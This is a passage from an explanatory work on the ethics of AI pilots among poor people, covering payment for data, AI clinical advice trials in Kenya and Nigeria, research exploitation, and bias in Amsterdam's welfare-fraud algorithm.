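Participants received a $5 card for a face scan and $180 for the speech project, but the scan paid more per hour if it took less than about 12 minutes. Underpayment for time was therefore probably not the main wrong in Atlanta.

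A higher fee doesn't fix deception, because the person still hasn't agreed to what the company is buying. If the contractors had offered $100 instead, a man who was told that the phone was not recording would still have had his face scanned without knowing it, and more people would probably have joined the queue and been deceived too. Higher pay doesn't fix coercion either. If a shelter told its residents to join the queue or lose their beds, a larger gift card would not make their choice free.

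A higher fee fixes underpayment. The only problem it could make worse is undue inducement, where the money clouds people's judgement of the risks, and that was not the main complaint in Atlanta. If the contractors hid the risks from the homeless people, those people could not have judged them properly whatever the fee.

The right amount depends on what the money is for. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of payment in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*. Reimbursement covers costs such as bus fares, compensation pays for time and inconvenience, and an incentive is anything extra, offered only to persuade people to join. By this scheme, almost all of the $180 looks like compensation for seven hours of work. A large payment for a long, dull task can therefore be fair, but an organisation can exploit people even with a small payment if it has picked them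 for their weakness or misled them.

None of the three kinds of payment covers the value of the data to the company, so even fully compensated participants could be exploited. If 2,000 speech participants all finished, their fees would total $360,000, or $72,000 for each of the five sponsors. Doubling the fees would cost each sponsor another $72,000, which is not much for a dataset that all five wanted. The stronger defence of the current rate is that the recordings also go to universities and nonprofits, and that the speakers should get better software.

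### Experiments on payment and risk

Ethicists long argued about undue inducement with little evidence from real decisions. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested for it in two real trials, one comparing ways to quit smoking and one on getting hospital patients to walk. They randomly varied the payment offered to each eligible patient and counted how many agreed to join.

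| Trial | No payment | Lower payment | Higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking (654 people) | 21.8% agreed | 35.9% at $200 | 47.1% at $500 |
| Walking in hospital (642 people) | 45.4% agreed | 48.1% at $100 | 43.0% at $300 |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial. Patients rated the risk of the research on a 10-point scale. If payment dulled their sense of risk, higher offers should have made people who saw a high risk less likely to refuse. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence of this in either trial, using a test designed to rule out all but a small effect. Higher payments also did not reduce the time patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form or their understanding of the trial.

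They also tested for what they called unjust inducement, in which money draws in poor people more strongly than others. The effect of payment did not depend on income to any worrying degree. This matters for AI pilots because concern about unjust inducement is the usual reason for keeping payments low in poor areas.

The trials have two main limits. First, both tested low-risk treatments, and Hitsman, a co-author, told Medical Xpress (2021) that payment might have a different effect on people considering something riskier, such as cancer treatment. This matters less for data collection, because a face scan or a voice recording carries much less physical risk than most medical research. Second, the participants were patients in contact with American hospitals and clinics, not people sleeping in a park. Halpern and colleagues eventually paid everyone the highest amount offered in their trial,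 according to the medical news site MDedge, so nobody lost money by being assigned a lower offer.

Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed the same data and found that payment was associated with smaller enrolment gaps between Black and white patients. This was a secondary analysis of two trials, only one of which had shown any overall effect, so other researchers need to replicate the finding. But it is consistent with the other evidence that some people stay out of research because they can't afford to join, and that paying them lets them take part.

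Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, tested whether money distorts people's judgement. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, and let some choose between a video in favour of eating insects and one against. The larger offer raised the share who picked the encouraging video from 81% to 89%. Among students who could watch a video, the share willing to eat the insects rose from 38% at $3 to 71% at $30.

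So money did push people towards one-sided information, as the theory of undue inducement predicts. Ambuehl then had the students handle the insects and state the lowest price they would now accept, which showed who regretted agreeing. By this measure, about a fifth of the choices were mistakes at $3 and just under a tenth at $30. When he corrected for the chance that the first offer had influenced the later price, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. But no way of weighing losses against gains favoured allowing the deal at $3 and banning it at $30.

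A second experiment, in which 406 people could take €20 to €80 for risking €100, had the same result. Ambuehl's participants faced small stakes, and the students in the first experiment were not desperate for money. His results are good evidence against the idea that higher pay leads ordinary people to make worse choices, but weaker evidence about someone who needs money for food that night.

### Whether poor people should be paid less

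Al and colleagues accept most of these findings but still want to limit incentives. They think the debate has focused on whether money distorts people's view of risk and neglected whether they remain free to refuse. A woman can understand a study perfectly, dislike the idea and join anyway because her rent is due. They also worry that large incentives would appeal most to poor people, who would then carry more than their share of the burden. Until there is better evidence, they suggest a limit of about €100.

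Other ethicists reply that low payments exclude poor people and underpay those who join. Someone who would lose a day's wages can't afford to take part for a token fee. Al and colleagues answer that keeping incentives small doesn't exploit anyone, since people are owed compensation for their time but not a bonus on top of it.

That answer works only if the organisation pays full compensation first. Al and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines and study documents seldom separate the two, so an ethics committee could easily apply a €100 limit to the whole payment. In the speech project, that would cut a disabled person's pay for the same seven hours by a third or more.

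Low fees can also cause the concentration that the limit is meant to prevent. A $5 gift card attracts people to whom $5 matters, and the Pixel workers said their managers relied on that. A $50 card might also have attracted office workers on their lunch break. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which examined payments to volunteers in Kenya, describes a similar pattern between countries. Sponsors can keep payments low by running studies where people have few other sources of cash, which critics call ethics dumping.

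The case for paying poor people less is therefore weak where the risk is low and the organisation tells the truth. Some participants may still be reluctant, and reluctance is hard to measure, but poor people accept unpleasant jobs for money every day, and a lower wage would not make those jobs more voluntary. A better safeguard is to set one rate for everyone, based on time, discomfort and loss of privacy, and to judge separately whether the risk is acceptable, since offering a homeless man $5 instead of $500 does not make a study less dangerous. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports the view that high pay is acceptable whenever the study itself is.

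High pay can still tempt people to hide facts that would disqualify them, which could be dangerous in a drug trial and would spoil the data in a speech project. The project's mentors dealt with this by listening to registrants' speech. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's had registered, and the mentors had turned away 463 of them because their speech was within the normal range.

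## AI advice in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

A patient who comes to a clinic with a fever has less freedom to refuse an AI trial than someone recording their voice for a company, who can decide at home and stop when tired. The patient needs treatment that day, and the AI system's mistakes could affect which medicine she takes home. In 2025 researchers tested AI advice for health workers in Nairobi, Kenya, and Kano, Nigeria. The advice could change patients' treatment in Nairobi, but the Kano study was designed to prevent this.

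### How AI Consult works

Penda Health is a social enterprise that has treated low- and middle-income families in Nairobi since 2012. Its 16 clinics are open day and night and handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. Kenya relies on clinical officers because it has few doctors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

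Penda built AI Consult to check the officers' work, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool in detail. When an officer fills in a key part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means it found no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

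In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

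Penda could not rely on tests of AI done elsewhere. Language models learn mostly from text produced in rich countries, so their advice may not suit the diseases, records and supplies of a Kenyan clinic. Early versions of the tool asked for medical tests that the clinics could not do. It also raised alerts when a child's record had no blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Staff who watched officers at work found that replies became much slower when many clinics used the tool at once, the same kind of delay that had disrupted eye screening in Thailand. Penda rewrote the software to fix the problem.

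Penda began live use of a first version in February 2024. Its quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been as high as about 3%, so the result supported continuing carefully but did not prove the tool was safe.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a new version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Penda and OpenAI then analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in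 about 57% without it and 49% with it.

This is fairly strong evidence that the tool improved what clinicians wrote down and decided, because it was assigned at random. But the physicians judged only the notes, and their agreement with each other was only fair. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped with the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients gave an answer.

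In the first month, clinicians using the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians without it would have. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. A clinic that buys the same software without similar coaching and feedback should expect smaller gains. Even when the tool's final rating of the treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of visits.

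The study had approval from Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a Nairobi-based health charity. The committee did not require separate consent. It reasoned that patients were getting the care they would have received anyway during Penda's rollout, and that the researchers used routine records without names. It accepted Penda's general consent form, which covers research on such records and follow-up calls. Patients had agreed to that form in about 78% of eligible visits, and the researchers excluded the other visits.

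The form let patients keep their records out of the analysis but not choose whether software checked their notes. Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians, so whether it was used for a patient depended on which clinician they saw. The committee's reasoning is defensible if Penda would have introduced the tool in the same way without the study. But patients still had little say over a new system that OpenAI had an interest in promoting. The next trial at the same clinics showed that asking them was feasible.

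### Alerts that nobody saw

AI Consult also ran in the background for clinicians who could not see its output, which let Penda compare the two groups fairly. One patient in the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died. The software had recorded several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs.

Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. In the other group, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model had recommended oxygen. This happened at an early stage, when red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

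Withholding the alerts was reasonable at the start, because nobody yet knew whether they helped. Staff also could not have checked them all, since about 40% of visits without the tool ended with an unresolved red alert. But Penda could have shown every clinician the alerts for a short list of emergencies, such as chest pain with a fast pulse. This would have made the comparison a little less precise, but it would have given patients in the control group some protection from dangers the software had already flagged.

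### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, a larger team began a formal trial at all 16 Penda clinics. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them, which makes this a cluster-randomised trial.

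The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group, or 2.2%, and for 94 of 4,654 in the other group, or 2.0%. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. The raw figures give

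$$\frac{102/4{,}591}{94/4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

so the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool before adjustment and 23% lower after it.

The likeliest explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw officers with the tool and 24 saw officers without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. Invented figures for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

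| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The researchers estimated the tool's effect with a model that allowed each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

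Adjustment is the right approach here, but it relied on only 196 failures among 103 officers, an average of fewer than two each. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm, so the trial did not show that patients did better. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the AI group had more failures in the raw count.

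The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some officers may also have kept good habits from the rollout, when clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts. If they then joined the group without the tool, the gap between the groups would have narrowed.

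### Safety, notes and consent

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The physicians thought the officers' response was justified in 284 cases, so officers often did too little with good advice. The sample contained only red alerts, so the physicians could not identify dangers the model had missed.

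The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial could provide little evidence about rare harms. A safety board reviewed the first 1,000 patients early and could recommend stopping the trial.

Officers with the tool also wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 consultations, their odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. But the researchers found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure.

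This time the researchers asked every patient for written consent before the consultation. They explained that an electronic tool that used AI would assist clinicians, but patients did not learn whether their own officer had it. Of 10,913 eligible patients, only 322 (about 3%) declined, which weakens any argument that asking for consent would make such studies impractical.

It is weaker evidence that patients felt free to refuse. They were ill, and the people asking them to take part were working inside the clinic that was about to treat them. Refusing kept patients out of the study but probably didn't prevent their officer from using the software, since Penda had switched it on for particular officers. Patients would have had a clearer choice if those who objected could have seen an officer without it.

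The trial excluded emergencies, people who could not give consent because of impaired mental capacity, and anyone the researchers could not contact afterwards. These exclusions protected some patients and made follow-up possible, but the findings provide little evidence about people without a reliable phone. Penda also has better records and more supervision than many clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in poorer clinics. This is plausible, though such clinics might lack the staff to make it work.

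### The Nigerian study

Reviewers who read a note cannot know what the health worker failed to notice, so a tool that prompts staff to write fuller notes could impress reviewers without improving care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility at two private clinics in Kano with 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main provider in understaffed rural clinics.

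Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan but did not tell the patient the diagnosis or order any treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version. The patient then saw a doctor, who examined them from scratch and treated them. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Afterwards, the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one had used the AI advice.

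The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors saw little improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38%. Plans also included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

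The laboratory results were mixed as well. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people without malaria, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. Of the 27 anaemia tests they added after seeing the advice, one was positive. The share of patients whose condition went untested did not clearly fall for any of the three diseases.

Then three senior academic doctors read the notes for 59 of the patients. They found that AI advice cut the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same 59 patients, the doctors who had examined them found a drop of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This gap is a reason for caution about the Penda results, because reviewers there also relied on written records.

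The Nigerian study does not prove the Penda gains were illusory. The academic doctors may have been better judges, especially of untreated high blood pressure, which seems to explain much of the disagreement. The Nigerian health workers had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers, and they used a different tool without Penda's months of coaching. They also knew their plans would not affect anyone. Still, the doctors in Kano had met the patients, and their scepticism is a good reason not to treat better notes as proof of better care.

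### How the design limited risk

The Kano study was a shadow test, but the health workers still read the advice and revised their plans on paper. They were only slightly better than chance at picking out the advice that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

In one case, the model advised a health worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker misunderstood and removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, but in a live pilot would have gone home with the drug and no confirmed diagnosis. Having a doctor make the decisions in this study prevented that.

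The design improved care for some participants. At one of the two clinics, patients normally saw a health worker, and the study gave them a doctor as well. But their visits were longer and included a repeated consultation and, in some cases, blood and urine samples. The researchers returned to patients whose extra tests showed something that needed treatment. Everyone gave informed consent, and ethics committees at Yale University and in Kano State approved the study.

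Having a doctor treat everyone in a study protects patients, but doctors are scarce in the places where such tools are supposed to help, and the design cannot measure whether the tool makes patients healthier. This design suits the stage before a live pilot. If the model had been giving dangerous advice, researchers could have found out in Kano without exposing anyone to it. Penda had tested its software before launch, but did not have comparable evidence when officers began using it with patients.

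### Exploitation that leaves both sides better off

A study can take unfair advantage of its participants even if it leaves them no worse off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished exploitation that harms people without their consent from exploitation that they agree to and benefit from. His lecture slides for NIH give the example of a driver stuck in a snow bank on a rural road late at night. A passer-by can pull the car out in two minutes and asks for $200. The driver is better off paying than spending the night in the snow, but the price seems unfair because it depends on the driver's desperation. Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's need.

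This kind of exploitation is puzzling. If a software company never tests its product in Kenya, few people would say that it has wronged Kenyan patients. Suppose it does run a test there, and the patients agree to it and get slightly better care, while the company keeps nearly all of the commercial value. Every patient is at least as well off as if the company had stayed away. If staying away was acceptable, it is hard to explain how running the test could be worse. Philosophers call the view that it cannot be worse the nonworseness claim.

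Some philosophers accept the claim and conclude that such deals are not seriously wrong. Others reply that dealing with people creates new duties. A restaurant has no duty to hire a particular person, but once it hires her it must pay her fairly. The starting point is also open to doubt. If rich countries and companies already owe something to people without basic health care, staying away is wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this possibility by distinguishing unfair deals from structural exploitation, in which the rules themselves favour one group.

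The reply about duties is the most useful one for AI pilots. A company that runs a pilot gets something from the patients, such as their records or evidence about its product, so it can reasonably owe them a share of the value even if it had no duty to run the pilot.

Third parties also shouldn't forbid every unfair deal. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends this position for low-paid work. Blocking a job that exploits workers but also benefits them may take that benefit away. An ethics committee faces the same problem when it reviews an unfair but beneficial trial. It should first try to improve the terms, and reject the trial only if the sponsor refuses or the risks are too high.

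### The HIV trials and the standard of care

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry listed two research practices that people often call exploitative: giving sick people a placebo when an effective treatment exists, and testing drugs in poor countries when mainly rich countries will use them. The best-known dispute about placebos concerned pregnant women with HIV in the 1990s.

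In 1994, researchers in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine cut the share of babies infected with HIV by their mothers from about 25% to 8%. Women took it for weeks during pregnancy and by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800, more than most health services in poor countries could afford. Researchers therefore tested shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In most of these trials, some women received a placebo.

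In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the trials were unethical because researchers could not have given pregnant women a placebo in the United States, where the long course was already the usual treatment. They thought the short course should be tested against the long one. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study.

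The heads of NIH and the CDC defended the placebo trials, arguing that women in these countries would not have received zidovudine without the trial, so the placebo left them no worse off. The researchers also argued that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than what they could offer, which was often nothing. A comparison with the long course might show that the short course was less effective, but not whether it was worth buying. In 1998 a trial in Thailand found that a short course halved transmission, and sponsors stopped using placebos in similar trials.

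The defenders took the standard of care to be what the women would get without the trial, while the critics took it to be what the women ought to get. A sponsor that uses the local standard can take advantage of poverty, because the worse the local service is, the less the sponsor has to provide. But a sponsor that must always provide the best treatment in the world may be unable to answer the question a poor country needs answered. The World Medical Association's current rules generally require a comparison with the best proven treatment, but allow exceptions for compelling scientific reasons if participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

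The Penda trial is easier to defend than the HIV trials. Officers without AI Consult gave their usual care, and nobody had shown that the tool made patients healthier, so the researchers were not withholding a proven treatment. That would change if a later study proved a benefit. The Kano researchers avoided the dispute by giving every patient a doctor while measuring what a health worker would have done.

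The defenders' argument about local needs also has a limit. Comparing an AI tool with the care at an overstretched clinic is reasonable if the clinic is deciding whether to use that tool. The comparison is much harder to justify if a company picks the clinic because almost any product would look good there, then uses the result to sell the product elsewhere.

### Two rules for sharing the benefits

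As trials moved abroad, ethicists also argued about what sponsors should provide to host communities after a trial. *Debating Moral Issues in Developing Countries* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2005) linked the growth of research in poorer countries to global commerce and drug companies' interest in new markets. The "reasonable availability" rule in international guidelines from 1993 required sponsors to make a successful product reasonably available to the community that had helped test it.

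The rule prevents the most obvious abuse, in which poor people test a drug they can never get. But it offers nothing if the product fails, and it sets no standard for how much benefit is enough. A cheap drug for a rare disease would satisfy the rule even if the company earned a fortune from the trial and the community gained almost nothing.

In the early 2000s a group of researchers and ethicists from Africa, Europe and the United States instead proposed "fair benefits", which lets the community choose from a wider range of benefits, such as health services during the study, training, equipment, jobs or a share of the profits. The community must be a real partner in the decision, and the agreement must be public so that other communities can see what sponsors have offered.

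Critics replied that poor communities have little bargaining power. If several countries compete for the same trial, each has a reason to ask for less, and the sponsor can get a deal that every party accepts but that offers the community little. Publishing agreements helps only if the earlier agreements were good. The two rules work better together, with access to a successful product as the minimum and negotiation over the rest.

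### Who gained from the clinic studies

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, and the Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but did not help design or analyse the trial. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the Nigerian study. The funding source matters most for the 2025 study, because OpenAI sold the model and also helped judge the results.

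Penda's chief medical officer began the work himself after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Penda chose OpenAI's model before the company offered support. Kenyan researchers helped design and lead the trial, and the team presented the findings to health ministry leaders. These facts do not fit well with the charge that a foreign company picked poor patients because they were easy to exploit. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. Officers with the tool prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics per patient.

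Penda keeps the tool, so its patients can continue to benefit if it works. Access is less certain for other clinics. Anyone can copy Penda's instructions for the model for free, but a test version of the full system costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month, and commercial use requires a separate negotiation. Every version that uses GPT-4o also depends on OpenAI's prices and on whether OpenAI keeps offering the model. An agreement on fair benefits could have fixed a price for Kenyan public clinics for several years.

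Much of the evidence is useful elsewhere. OpenAI learned that alerts must arrive while a clinician is still deciding, and that staff need coaching before they act on them. It could have learned both in a British or American clinic. OpenAI's most valuable customers are outside Kenya, and it now offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified professionals in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). That is a separate product, and there is no sign that the Kenyan data went into it.

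However, researchers could learn only in Kenya whether this tool helps clinical officers with the country's diseases, drugs and workload. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that the results may not carry over to richer countries, where standards of care are already high. The trial therefore passes the Belmont Report's selection test, but it would pass more convincingly if it had included public or rural clinics, where people have the fewest alternatives and the tool is supposed to do the most good.

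The trial's effect on later decisions is harder to defend. It did not show that patients benefited, but Mateen told Michigan Public that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. In January 2026, five months before the results appeared in print, the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million investment with OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity. The announcement covered AI tools in general. Expansion is not reckless, because AI Consult is cheap and raised no clear safety concern. But patients took part to find out whether the tool would help people like them, and the trial did not settle that.

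The sponsors could answer the question during the expansion by introducing the tools in randomly ordered stages and using the clinics still waiting as a comparison group. If each clinic saw only 20 patients a day, 1,000 clinics would see 139,000 patients within a week.

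## Amsterdam's welfare-check algorithm

Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) checked welfare applicants themselves, whereas AI Consult checked the work of health workers on behalf of their patients. In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on new welfare applications to flag those that might contain serious errors or fraud. Few governments have prepared such a system so carefully. Amsterdam tried the model on old applications, measured the bias of its own caseworkers, corrected the model and later opened it to journalists. The live pilot still went badly, and the city dropped the system within months.

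Officials had reason to be careful. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, quotes city staff who hoped to show that a government could learn from such failures.

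### How Smart Check scored an application

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators. Smart Check took over that first screening. It combined 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. It left out sex, nationality and age but, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the designers knew that the remaining features might still correlate with such characteristics. The number of addresses, for instance, could differ between recent arrivals and long-settled residents.

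When an application was flagged, an employee first worked through a six-question checklist and could clear it. Otherwise an investigator took over and advised another employee, who made the decision. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, and the applicant's first payment could be delayed. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

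### Who was missing from the training data

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. The data left out people whom caseworkers had passed without an investigation, and they made up most of the population the model would later score.

This kind of distribution shift makes a risk score misleading. Suppose that 7% of ordinary applications need an investigation, compared with 50% of the past cases, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If a past case with a score of 0.56 has a 56% chance of needing an investigation, an ordinary application with the same score has only about a 9% chance. A threshold that looks strict on the training data will therefore flag far too many people in practice.

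The city admitted that staff had applied the labels subjectively. More files from the same archive would only have repeated any bias in those labels, as with the imaginary benefits office's past decisions. A random sample of ordinary applications, checked on paper with no effect on the applicants, would have supplied the missing cases and let the city label everyone by one standard.

### The shadow test

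The city next ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

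The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city therefore knew before it changed anything that the standard of care was not neutral.

This was a good use of a shadow test. It found a serious gap without anyone losing a payment or being visited by an investigator. Its weakness was that staff did not re-examine the applications the model had not flagged, so the city had to rely on the caseworkers' original judgement about them.

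### Two measures of fairness that conflict

To measure whether the model treated groups unequally, the city used the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group, divided by the size of the group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that each group should bear it equally. The main alternative was the false discovery rate, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number flagged, and shows how far an investigator can trust a flag.

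Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for the city's original model. The last row here follows from the others by arithmetic.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share whose cases staff considered worth investigating | 47.0% | 59.7% |

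The high figures in the last row suggest that these results come from past investigations and not from ordinary applications.

By the false positive share, the model was unfair to non-Dutch people. By the false discovery rate, it was unfair to Dutch people, because a flag against them was more often wrong. A simple equation links the two measures:

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{false discovery rate}$$

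For both measures to be equal across groups, the model must flag the same share of each group. It flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. It therefore found 209 of the 470 cases that staff considered worth investigating, or 44%. To match both measures, it would have to flag 346 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and be right about 209. But the non-Dutch group had 597 such cases per 1,000, so the model would find only 35% of them. Both measures can be equal across groups only if the model misses more cases in the group that has more of them.

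When the true rates differ between two groups, a model that finds the same proportion of real cases in both cannot equalise both the false discovery rate and the share of people wrongly flagged. If Smart Check had found 44% of the cases in each group, with a false discovery rate of 39.6% in each, it would still have wrongly flagged 17.4% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which is nearly the gap it actually had. Lighthouse Reports calls such conflicts mathematically guaranteed, which is right unless the model is made worse at finding cases in one group.

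The model could still be biased, because the "true" rates are only the judgements of past investigators. If those investigators labelled non-Dutch people's paperwork more harshly, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is bias, and no fairness measure calculated from their labels can reveal it.

The city's measure, the false positive share, also understated the disparity for honest applicants. Among people with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The city's measure gives a ratio of only 1.3 to 1, because it divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including people whose applications had problems. The first ratio probably matters more to an honest migrant.

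### How the city reweighted the data

The city tried to remove the gap by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. The standard method, set out by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, gives each case this weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share in the group} \times \text{share with the label}}{\text{share with both}}$$

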